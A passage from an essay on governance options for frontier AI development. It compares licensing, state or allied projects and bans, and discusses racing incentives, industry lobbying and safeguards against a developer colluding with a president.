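| Licences or charters | Slower, if the regulator controls training | Little change | Better | Companies keep their staff; regulator may lack experts | Yes |
| Public stake of 5% | No change | Little change | Little change | No change | Yes |
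| Public developer | Little change, or one more competitor | Slightly less | Better, for its own models | Uncertain | On a small scale |
| Open global investment | Slightly less between countries | Ownership spreads, control may not | Better for shareholders only | No change | Mostly exists already |
| Allied partnership | Ends among members, eventually | Several governments share it | Better for members' citizens | Good, if companies' staff join | Unlikely |
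| State project | Ends at home, may worsen abroad | Much more | Poor if secret | Depends on recruiting staff | Perhaps in an emergency |
| Ban | Ends only if worldwide | Less for developers, more for inspectors | Better | Needs inspectors, not inventors | Unlikely in America, more so worldwide |

How competently a new arrangement would be run depends mostly on whether the same few thousand researchers would work under it. A government can take over a data centre, but it can't force researchers to have good ideas. A civil servant's salary wouldn't attract many of Anthropic's employees, given what their shares are worth, though people that rich can also afford a pay cut. A ban avoids this problem because enforcing it means counting chips and inspecting buildings, which takes much less talent than developing superintelligence.

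The state project could be more feasible than it looks. The president already has emergency powers over industry, and a frightening attack by AI agents could create support for using them within weeks. An allied partnership needs several parliaments to agree on budgets, sites and secrets, and even a crisis might not make them agree quickly enough. But a project created in a panic would be the least likely to start with a strong board and an open safety case.

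### Whether one project would end the race

Merging the American developers would stop them racing one another, but it would not end their race with China. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect. With three companies racing, a developer would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least about 8.3%. With two equal competitors, that threshold falls to about 4.3%, so they would be more careful.

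However, Gan assumes that the winner gets half of everything at stake, whereas two governments might believe that the winner would permanently dominate the loser. If the winner took everything, the threshold for two competitors would be 8%, almost the same as for three companies. On these assumptions, replacing a commercial race with a military one would hardly increase caution. The outlook is even worse in Polborn's model, where two competitors are usually the worst case.

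Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under light regulation of private companies and under an American national project. In their ratings, the national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but raises the risk of war from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control as low only under an internationally coordinated halt. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, and their ratings are judgments. But the equal ratings for private and national development make sense if, as they believe, nobody in either setting knows how to control superintelligent AI.

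A single project would have two advantages. It could pool the American companies' chips and talent to build a larger lead, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model lets the leader take more safety precautions. It would also simplify a treaty, because the government could commit its whole programme, whereas today it would have to bind several companies first. Both advantages depend on leaders who would rather use a lead to slow down than to win outright. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep the option of slowing down open from the start, and to abandon the rush to AGI if the evidence shows that nobody can build it safely.

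### Whether a government under the developers' influence could run these designs

Most of these designs give officials more to decide, and developers already have many ways to influence officials. Some designs would create far more opportunities for that influence than others. A licensing agency has to judge every large training run, and the developer can lobby over each decision. A cap on computing power requires one hard political fight, after which inspectors mostly measure how much is used, although the industry would resist every attempt to lower the cap.

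State control wouldn't end lobbying by AI companies. Bostrom observes that American defence contractors have protected their independence quite well, even though the government is their main customer and supervises them closely. They lobby heavily, hire former officials and put factories in important politicians' districts. Companies working for a state AI project could do the same, and would know more about the technology than the people supervising them.

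The industry doesn't always win, as the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state laws showed. OpenAI also had to make concessions because two attorneys general could each have taken it to court. Dividing power among several bodies therefore seems a better safeguard than searching for one incorruptible regulator. Congress could, for example, let a federal agency, a state attorney general or a court each stop a dangerous training run, so that a developer would have to win over all three. The drawback is that a president's ally in any one of them could halt a company for bad reasons.

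Companies and governments can influence each other, and the worst case may be a company and a president who want the same thing. *Training AGI in Secret* argues that even a developer with terrible intentions would tell the White House about its progress, because a whistleblower might get the project shut down if the president did not know about it. A president who was already part of the plan would treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Licensing, state ownership or a public stake would offer little protection against such an alliance if the president also controlled the regulator. The law would therefore need to guarantee that Congress and outside researchers saw the same safety reports as the White House.
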